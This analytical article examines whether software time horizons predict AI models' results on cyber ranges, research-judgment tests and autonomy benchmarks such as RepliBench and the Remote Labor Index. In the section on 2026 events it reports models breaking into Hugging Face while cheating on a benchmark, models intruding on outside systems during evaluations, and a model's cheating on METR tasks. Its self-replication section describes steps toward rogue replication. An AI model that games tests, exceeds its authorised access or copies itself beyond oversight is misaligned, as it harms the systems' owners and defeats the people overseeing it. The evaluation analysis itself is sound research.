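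A doubling time comes from the slope of a line fitted to horizons and release dates. Software and cyber horizons can have the same doubling time even if models above the software trend are no more likely than others to be above the cyber trend. For example, Opus 4.6 and Codex have software horizons that differ nearly twofold and cyber horizons that differ by 3%, but because they came out at the same time, these gaps have almost no effect on either slope.

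AISI also fits its trend only to the most capable models at each point in time, and the models that set cyber records may not be the ones that set software records. If one company always had the best hacking model and another always had the best programming model, both records could still double every four or five months. The growth rates would match, but a long software horizon would be a sign that a model was not the best hacker.

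Similar growth rates are still useful for forecasting the abilities of next year's best models, but the rates have only recently agreed. In November 2025, comparing AISI's eight-month doubling time with METR's recent rate would have suggested that cyber ability was growing about half as fast as software ability.

### Token budgets

Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million made its cyber horizon 3.4 times as long. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. The evaluator chooses this budget, and the choice changes whether the model appears better at programming or at hacking. Its cyber horizon is about half its software horizon with two million tokens, but more than one and a half times as long with ten million.

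AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, studied this effect on their private tasks. They gave models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Models released in November 2025 gained more from large budgets than earlier ones did. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

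If models gain at different rates from extra tokens, the token budget can change their ranking. Suppose model A solves 30% of a set of exercises with two million tokens and gains two percentage points per doubling, while model B solves 25% and gains five. With 50 million tokens, A solves 39% and B solves 48%. A test with a low limit would rank them in the wrong order for an attacker who can pay for more tokens. The extra tokens are also cheap, as AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60.

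AISI still uses its 2.5-million-token limit because without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit makes old and new models comparable but understates new models' abilities more, so cyber horizons have probably grown faster than AISI's trend suggests. The same may not be true of software horizons, since METR results cited by AISI suggest that success on some software tasks stops improving at large budgets. If so, raising the budget for both kinds of test would lengthen cyber horizons more than software horizons, which would change the correlation between them for the same models.

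The software around the model also affects scores. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of agent and model on new exercises from a live competition. The best combination scored enough points to rank second among the top ten human teams and cost $96 in usage fees. Agents that could plan over many steps and use interactive tools did best. Weaker models scored about equally badly with every agent design, so testing with a poor agent would underestimate a strong model more than a weak one.

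The same study found that some exercises that are hard for people are easy for agents, and vice versa. For example, an exercise that needs constant interaction with a running system can be manageable for a person but hard for an agent. This adds noise to every cyber horizon, because the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a version of its capability index that is based on hacking tests and uses no human timings. The general index includes almost no such tests, so Epoch AI first refits it with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. It then holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

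Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness. Far fewer test whether it can find a new one, and only one focuses on defence. The index also uses AISI's exercises and network simulations, along with Lyptus's results on two benchmarks, so a match between the Cyber ECI and AISI's or Lyptus's horizons would not be fully independent confirmation.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used the index to judge Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in cyber ability. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

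Some commentators had seen no difference between the two models, partly because several early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The seven-month figure is for the stronger version that Anthropic gave to partner companies in April 2026. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so the gap became clear only when researchers released harder ones.

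The Cyber ECI can't show whether hacking ability is improving faster or slower than general ability, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on every version of the index. Even if hacking ability had improved twice as much as general ability between those two models, the cyber and general indexes would both rise by 20 points.

Sudden jumps and differences between models in the same generation remain visible. Stretching or squeezing the scale also doesn't affect a lead measured in months, because the trend line still reaches a given model's score on the same date. The seven-month lead can therefore be compared with a lead in general capability, as long as each is measured against its own trend.

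### Was Mythos Preview equally far ahead in general?

METR measured only the early version. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI notes that including it shortens the software doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0, which gives a rough idea of how far the model was above the trend line. If the trend is based on about ten models spread evenly from September 2024 to February 2026, the early version would need to be about half a doubling above the line, or two months ahead. Because AISI rounded both doubling times, the lead could be anywhere from one to three months.

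In hacking, the early version was close to GPT-5.5, and so about three months ahead. This version's software and cyber leads were about the same size, so its software horizon was a reasonable guide to its cyber scores.

The April version is harder to judge because METR has not published a horizon for it. Barry used Anthropic's internal capability index to forecast a software horizon of 34 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours two months earlier, and normal progress would have raised that to about 17 hours by April. On these figures, the April version was four to five months ahead of the trend. Donahue (*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, 2026) used a different combination of benchmark scores and predicted only 16 hours, which would put the model on the trend.

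So the April version's general lead was between zero and five months, and its cyber lead was between three and 13 months. The middle of the cyber range is higher, which suggests that Mythos Preview improved more at exploiting software than at other things. But the ranges overlap, and both general estimates are forecasts starting from the very uncertain horizon of Opus 4.6. Comparing METR's horizon for the early version with cyber scores for the April version makes hacking look like more of an exception than it was.

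One of Anthropic's tests shows a much larger jump. Activant Capital's *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked both models to exploit weaknesses it had already found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Software time horizons would not have predicted a ninetyfold increase between models released two months apart. But when a model almost never succeeds at a task, even a moderate gain in ability can multiply its successes many times.

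The jump may also be limited to exploiting weaknesses rather than finding them. Epoch AI found little evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The company AISLE found that small open models could recognise several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Hacking therefore involves at least two abilities, and a software time horizon could predict one better than the other.

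### Simulated network attacks

A real attack requires many steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to take over from a starting point inside. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 14 hours. With ten million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the token budget to 100 million improved results by up to 59%.

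The best run by any of the seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps account for only about six of the 14 hours of expert work. The first 22 steps take an expert about 16 minutes each, and the last ten take about 48 minutes each. Counting steps therefore overstates how close that run came to success.

Opus 4.6 provides a rough check on which horizon predicts better. If its success rate falls with task length as in the earlier worked example, its software horizon of 12 hours implies a success rate of about 47% on a 14-hour task, while its cyber horizon of 3.2 hours implies about 22%. It never completed the attack, even though AISI allowed far more tokens than Lyptus had, so the prediction from the cyber horizon was closer but still too high.

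Long attacks can reveal differences between models that score about the same on short tasks. Suppose one model succeeds at 95% of individual steps and another at 98%. A test of single steps would need hundreds of tasks to tell them apart. But if an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it, the first model completes it 19% of the time (0.95³²) and the second 52%. Real agents can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so these numbers only show the direction of the effect.

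In an extreme case, Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model succeeded about 80% of the time on single tasks in exploiting software and attacking networks, but completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Irregular later reported that GPT-5.3 Codex also completed none. Gemini 3 Pro completed none either, according to the scores that Epoch AI collected. Mythos Preview completed 29%.

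Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, at the bottom of that list, both scored zero, even though METR measured software horizons of about four hours for the first and more than six for the second. A test that is too hard hides differences between models, just as a saturated one does, so scores on a multi-stage attack test can only correlate with horizons among models strong enough to complete some of it.

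AISI's comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rely on small samples. On AISI's hardest short exercises, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and the early Mythos Preview 69%, well within the margin of error. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs on the 32-step attack and Mythos Preview in three. AISI then tested the newer Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed the industrial control range in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. The Cyber ECI also favors the newer version, so it probably was better, but ten runs on one network were too few to show that.

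The clearest separation between models so far came in December 2026 on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. It has stronger security than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

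Lee reported general index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling, GPT-6 Astra's software horizon should be about 1.7 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The general index ranked the two models correctly, but nobody could have inferred from a four-point gap that GPT-6 Astra would always succeed and GPT-5.6 Sol never would. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, halfway between them, so nobody could have predicted from its general score which model's result it would match more closely.

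These ranges still have no human defenders to notice an intrusion and respond. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests should now include them, because simpler settings no longer challenge the models enough. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. They would also be less like METR's tasks, which have no opponent, so software horizons may predict their results less well.

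### Did the scores anticipate the events of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Epoch AI notes that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company in April.

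The tests predicted what would happen less well. They measure whether a model can attack a target when told to, but the Hugging Face break-in began with models that had been given a different goal. Neither cyber scores nor software horizons measure how likely that is. GPT-5.6 Sol's later failure on Zero Energy also shows that a model can fail a hard cyber range and still take part in a real intrusion, at least alongside a stronger model.

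Anthropic then reported that its own models had broken into outside companies' systems several times during evaluations, without finding or exploiting any complex vulnerabilities. A model doesn't need a high cyber score to break into weakly protected systems. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets in which it estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. AISI's cyber horizon for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's flagship coding model that autumn, was 16 minutes. Human operators can break a long attack into short tasks, so a short horizon for unassisted work doesn't rule out serious harm.

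The number of serious software vulnerabilities made public also rose sharply after April. Twenty-one large organisations published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before Mythos Preview. This fits the rise in cyber scores, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search for vulnerabilities. Some of the increase therefore came from people searching harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

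METR's horizons came too late to serve as a warning for these models. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. It then listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon, although AISI had published cyber results for GPT-5.5 by the end of April. Anyone relying on software horizons to decide on cyber safeguards that spring would have had no number for GPT-5.5 and only a lower bound for a weaker version of Mythos Preview, though these were the two strongest hacking models.

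## Do time horizons predict results on AI research evaluations?

Building a better AI system involves both engineering with a clear, fast score, such as making a training script run faster, and judgment, such as deciding which experiment is worth running or whether a result means what it seems to mean. METR built its original horizon suite, including the RE-Bench problems, from tasks that a program can score, so a long horizon is more direct evidence of engineering skill than of judgment.

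### Machine learning problems outside METR's suite

WeirdML, one of the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has 17 unusual machine learning problems. In one, each example is a set of 512 points, some of which form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, while the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to name the shape within two minutes on a single graphics processor.

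*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to these problems. WeirdML's creator couldn't afford to time people, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on each problem. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure at each of the five scores, and a logistic curve fitted to these results gives the 50% horizon. The record horizon doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8. METR's doubling time for models since 2023, about 4.3 months, falls inside that interval.

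The table compares the two horizons for five models. WeirdML's creator tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, while METR's figure is for the first version.

| Model | WeirdML horizon | METR horizon | WeirdML ÷ METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 hours | 3.6 hours | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.3 hours | about 4 hours | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 hours | about 6.6 hours | 4.6 |
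| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 hours | about 12 hours | 3.1 |

The five models have the same order on both measures, so their rank correlation is 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the WeirdML list includes only models that set a new record. Each listed model therefore beats all the earlier ones, and the table shows only that METR's horizons also rose with release date. Claude Opus 4.5 is missing, presumably because it didn't beat Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a few days earlier. Opus 4.5 had the longer horizon on METR's tasks, so in the one informative comparison between models of the same age, the model with the longer horizon seems to have scored lower on WeirdML.

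METR's horizons are more useful for roughly estimating the length of a model's WeirdML horizon. For the four recent models, multiplying METR's horizon by about 4.3 gives the WeirdML horizon to within about 35%. Errors in either measurement could easily be that large.

The multiplier means little because nobody has timed people on WeirdML. Before seeing the language models' estimates, WeirdML's creator guessed the human times for three problems. These guesses were a third as long as the models' estimates for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. Adjusting all the estimates to fit these guesses lowers the horizons by a factor of three to eight, which brings them close to METR's, though the creator thinks this is probably a coincidence. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 months to 5.7.

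WeirdML also shows a problem with using human time to predict success in research. When the creator fitted separate curves for high and low scores, GPT-5's time horizon was shorter for the high ones. GPT-5 was therefore less likely to reach a high score on one problem than a low score on another, even if both would take a person equally long. The creator suggests that some goals take people a long time because they require a lot of routine code, which AI writes quickly, while others require a clever idea and some trial and error. Time horizons count both kinds of goal as equally difficult if they take a person the same time. Bias in the time estimates could explain part of the difference between high and low scores, but the creator expects real human timings to show it too.

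Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on the second version of WeirdML, although progress had accelerated on three other measures, mainly of programming and mathematics. Developers train models heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but their recent training has not focused on working without external tools, as models do on WeirdML. Epoch AI could easily have missed a change of pace, though, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

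### Research tasks inside AI companies

A company's own research tasks often lack the complete instructions that benchmark problems come with. OpenAI has measured how often its coding agents complete such tasks without human help. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of the research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). These are all engineering tasks, so success varies widely even within the kind of work that METR's suite covers.

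A 46% success rate is much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, models such as GPT-6 Astra have time horizons of about a working week. If OpenAI's agents had a 40-hour horizon and the β of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, they would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks.

The difference may come largely from whose working time defines a task's length. METR times people who are new to the task, and newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix problems in METR's code. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the time its own researchers would need, a three-hour task might take an outsider 15 to 54 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should then succeed between 44% and 70% of the time, a range that includes the measured 46%. The factor of 5 to 18 comes from a handful of tasks, but it shows that the two results don't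 have to conflict.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. Naam converted models' ECI scores into 80% time horizons and compared them with the 80% horizons implied by company data. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and implies that the estimate was about 12 minutes.

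The factor of 33 is fairer because it compares like with like. But it depends on the conversion from ECI to horizons, which was off by a factor of two for some models even within METR's range. Critics have also objected that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, and impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85) to succeed on 80% of all tasks. This raises the odds of success it needs on possible tasks from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. With a β of 0.6, its 80% horizon becomes five times shorter, while its 50% horizon falls by only a third.

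Impossible tasks and the insiders' advantage could together explain a gap of 25 to 90 times, a range that includes both of Naam's like-for-like figures. METR's horizons may therefore be accurate for METR's tasks but far too long to forecast what an agent will finish unaided in a research team. A company's own success rates are better evidence for that forecast.

How precisely a task is specified can matter as much as its length. In March 2026, Cotra guessed that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler. METR's tasks are less precisely specified, and the longest horizon measured on them at the time was about 12 hours.

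People directing an agent can supply the missing detail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, said the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November success rates, for agents working alone on much shorter tasks, are compatible with that claim because the people directing the intern choose the task, spot misunderstandings and decide when the result is good enough.

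### Designing evaluations and weighing arguments

METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5 stronger at engineering than at research judgment. In June 2026, it tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of them related to AI research. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

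A single open-ended task can't establish how large the gap is. METR's November 2026 update added more tasks of this kind. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, which is part of METR's own work, and METR's researchers score the design. In the other, the model scores philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

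Models have still improved at evaluation design. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The count of useful designs didn't reflect this improvement because it stayed at zero. A model with a modest ability could also score zero by chance. If METR's staff had read 20 designs, for example, a model that produced a useful one 14% of the time would have had a 5% chance of producing none.

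Time horizons and design ratings have both risen over the past year, but two ratings a year apart can't show whether horizons predict ratings. A better test would compare several models from the same few months to see whether those with longer horizons also design better evaluations. Experts need time to read each design, so this data will accumulate slowly. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

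The evidence shows that a time horizon can't be treated as a level of research ability. If a person needs a week to design a good evaluation, a model with a one-week horizon should succeed about half the time. But the models METR tested in November, some with horizons of about a week, produced nothing its staff could use.

### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, tested a narrower kind of judgment, choosing the better of two research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers had marked as strongly confident, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

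They estimate that another researcher would also choose the preferred proposal in 77% of the pairs. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose it in 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The test may be too small and noisy to support a conclusion. A score of 60% on 92 pairs has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Fable 5 matched 55 of the 92 preferences, and a model that guessed at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If ten models all guessed, the chance that at least one of them did that well would be about one in three.

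This objection is strongest against comparisons between models. Two equally good models would differ by ten points or more about one time in six, so a gap of that size would be little evidence that one is better. But models probably do agree with experienced researchers less often (60%) than those researchers agree with one another (77%), since that gap is about two and a half standard errors, allowing for uncertainty in both figures.

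The test is also too small to show reliably whether research judgment improves as horizons lengthen. Two models would need to differ by about 20 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is twice Fable 5's lead over random guessing.

TASTE's design may also weaken any correlation with horizons. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may be more alike in quality than proposals from different people, which would make the choices harder and the gap between good and bad judges smaller. Filtering for confident judgments has the opposite effect, since it removes the closest calls. The correct answers are researchers' preferences, not experimental results, so a model could be marked wrong for finding a flaw the researchers missed, although nothing in the results suggests this.

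### When experiments can replace judgment

Poor judgment matters less when ideas are easy to test. TASTE requires choosing between proposals before anyone runs them, but Baig and colleagues note that some parts of safety research are fairly easy to measure. In those parts, an agent can try an idea and find out whether it worked.

Suppose one idea in ten is good and testing an idea takes almost no time or computing power. An agent that picks 20 ideas at random and tests them will find at least one good one 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If each test takes a month and a large share of the company's computing power, testing 20 ideas is impractical, so judging which ideas to test matters much more.

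A software horizon should therefore predict research results best where experiments take little time and compute and the score is reliable, because the work is then mostly writing code, running it and reading the result. An example is making a training script for a small model run faster. Forecasting the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet is at the other extreme, and Baig and colleagues give it as an example of safety research without a checkable answer.

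Agents doing research in companies can also have much larger budgets than agents in research evaluations. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. With that much computing power, an agent can try far more ideas than it could under an evaluator's token budget, so a company could get better research out of a model than its test scores suggest.

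### Is AI speeding up research?

A high score on an AI research evaluation doesn't guarantee that AI is speeding up research, because research can only go as fast as its slowest parts allow. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose engineering takes up 60% of researchers' time and judgment takes up the rest. If agents make the engineering ten times as fast, research goes about 2.2 times as fast. If they make it a hundred times as fast, research still goes only about 2.5 times as fast. On these assumptions, a model's time horizon could keep doubling with little further effect on the pace of research.

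Real research is more flexible than the formula, since when engineering takes less effort, teams can run more experiments and rely less on choosing the right one. It also has limits that the formula leaves out, such as computing power. OpenAI expects its overall research progress to lag behind measures of activity, such as how much code its researchers write and how many experiments they run.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the speed-up at Anthropic. Its researchers studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase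 to AI.

The estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, but not all of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described what was missing. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check which of these the estimate depends on.

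The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, which Barry also used to predict time horizons. Scores on it have recently risen by about 29 points a year. Mowshowitz reports that this is 1.9 times the earlier pace, which would make the earlier pace about 15 points a year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a similar factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in a private Anthropic risk report.

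The rise in the index has more than one plausible explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is still an acceleration, but noticeably less than a doubling. The jump could come from model size, with no help from AI researchers. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit a jump with no change in the growth rate, and that the case for acceleration depends on including unreleased models.

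This evidence can't confirm that time horizons predict research acceleration. An index of scores on well-specified tasks is closely related to a time horizon, so when one grows faster, the other should too, whatever the cause. Such an index also can't show whether Anthropic's models have become better at judgment. To test the connection, researchers would need an independent measure of research progress at several companies whose models have different horizons, such as how much computing power each new training method saves. They would also have to allow for a delay, because a model's help with research shows up only in later models.

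METR had no time horizons for Anthropic's unreleased models, which mattered most. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try them, and relied instead on the company's records and interviews. A horizon based only on public models would therefore have lagged behind the systems already helping with research inside Anthropic.

This delay matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI accelerates research. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report of August 2026 described a substantial speed-up that less than doubled the pace of research. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and treated a higher figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible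 that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR uses more than time horizons to judge research ability before a release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and trends from earlier models, and added a few tests of its own. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, so it has a clear score. In Sunlight, the model conducts open-ended research and writes a report. A third test covers conceptual reasoning. Testing these abilities separately can reveal a model that trains networks very well but chooses the wrong research questions.

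## Do time horizons predict results on autonomy evaluations?

To operate without human help, an AI system would need money and computing power, a way to copy itself to other machines, and the ability to work on a project for weeks and learn from experience. A time horizon measured on software tasks plausibly reflects the skills needed for self-copying and long programming projects, because both consist largely of writing commands, reading errors and fixing them.

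Time horizons cover the other parts of autonomy poorly. METR's tasks don't involve customers, banks or identity checks, so they don't test whether an agent can obtain money. METR also starts every run afresh, so an agent can't use what it learned in one attempt to improve in the next. A horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not an agent's running time, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't show that an agent can work unattended for 40 hours.

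### Self-replication

AISI's RepliBench, introduced in 2025, has 20 evaluations of skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them, which cover obtaining the model's weights (the files containing the trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

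In AISI's own tests, the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose over much the same period, from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. But this again shows only that both abilities improved over time. AISI doesn't name the models behind its replication scores, so outsiders can't match them with METR's horizons to calculate a correlation, or even to check whether the two measures rank models in the same order.

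The results for separate skills are more informative. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well on AISI's simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy a model onto a new machine and keep access to it. Based on software time horizons, we would expect the opposite, since copying a model and keeping access look more like METR's tasks. But AISI may have made its money tasks easier, so this is only weak evidence against using horizons.

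An average success rate over all the steps can also be misleading. Suppose an agent has to complete four steps in sequence. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it completes all four 13% of the time. If it succeeds at two of them 90% of the time and the other two 30% of the time, its average is still 60%, but it completes all four only 7% of the time. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. That judgement may no longer hold, because the best models of late 2026 have far longer horizons than the ones AISI tested.

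METR has used software horizons as evidence about this risk. In 2025, it estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. METR also considered whether OpenAI had changed the model's design or training in ways that mattered for risk. Inferring low risk from a short horizon is reasonable, because a model that often fails at software tasks of a few hours would probably fail somewhere in a long replication attempt.

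It is much harder to apply when the horizon is uncertain. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives estimates of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, a difference of more than four and a half doublings.

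Some evaluators also test whether a model could avoid human oversight, which software horizons don't measure.

### Long projects and paid work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests paid work rather than dangerous capabilities, but its projects are long and realistic. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover.

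An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients, so it doesn't test whether an agent could find customers or get paid.

The table pairs METR's horizons with scores from Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The horizon for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from METR's original task suite.

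| Model | Software horizon | RLI score | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 6.6 hours | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 3.8% | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 4 hours | 1.3% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 to 2.7 hours | 2.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 minutes | 0.8% | 2 |

The rank correlation is 0.82, but with seven models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.97. Much of the correlation also comes from release dates. Among the seven pairs of models released within two months of each other, the model with the longer horizon had the higher RLI score in four, barely more than expected by chance. Even this comparison is unreliable, because the scores in each pair differ by at most six projects. Seven models with scores this close to zero are too few for a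 useful detrended correlation.

The table shows more clearly that horizons predict the level of success badly. A model with a 12-hour horizon should complete about half of projects that take a person 11.5 hours, but Opus 4.6 completed 4% of the index. Much of the work involves images, 3D models, sound and graphical programs, which METR's software tasks rarely require. The scoring is also stricter. METR found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

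Researchers can't fix this by calculating a separate horizon for freelance work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* plotted success against human working time for three newer models and found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. METR's method only works if success falls with task length, because otherwise the curve has no meaningful 50% point. The three models completed only 15 to 38 projects each, so chance could hide a gentle downward slope, but one as steep as on METR's tasks would almost certainly have shown up. AI still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but it can finish in minutes some digital art and programming jobs that would take a person hours.

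Scores have since risen quickly. The next table shows the RLI scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* alongside the same models' results on two programming benchmarks and the ECI.

| Model | RLI | ECI | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 174 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | not available | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 169 | 42.8% | 65.5% |
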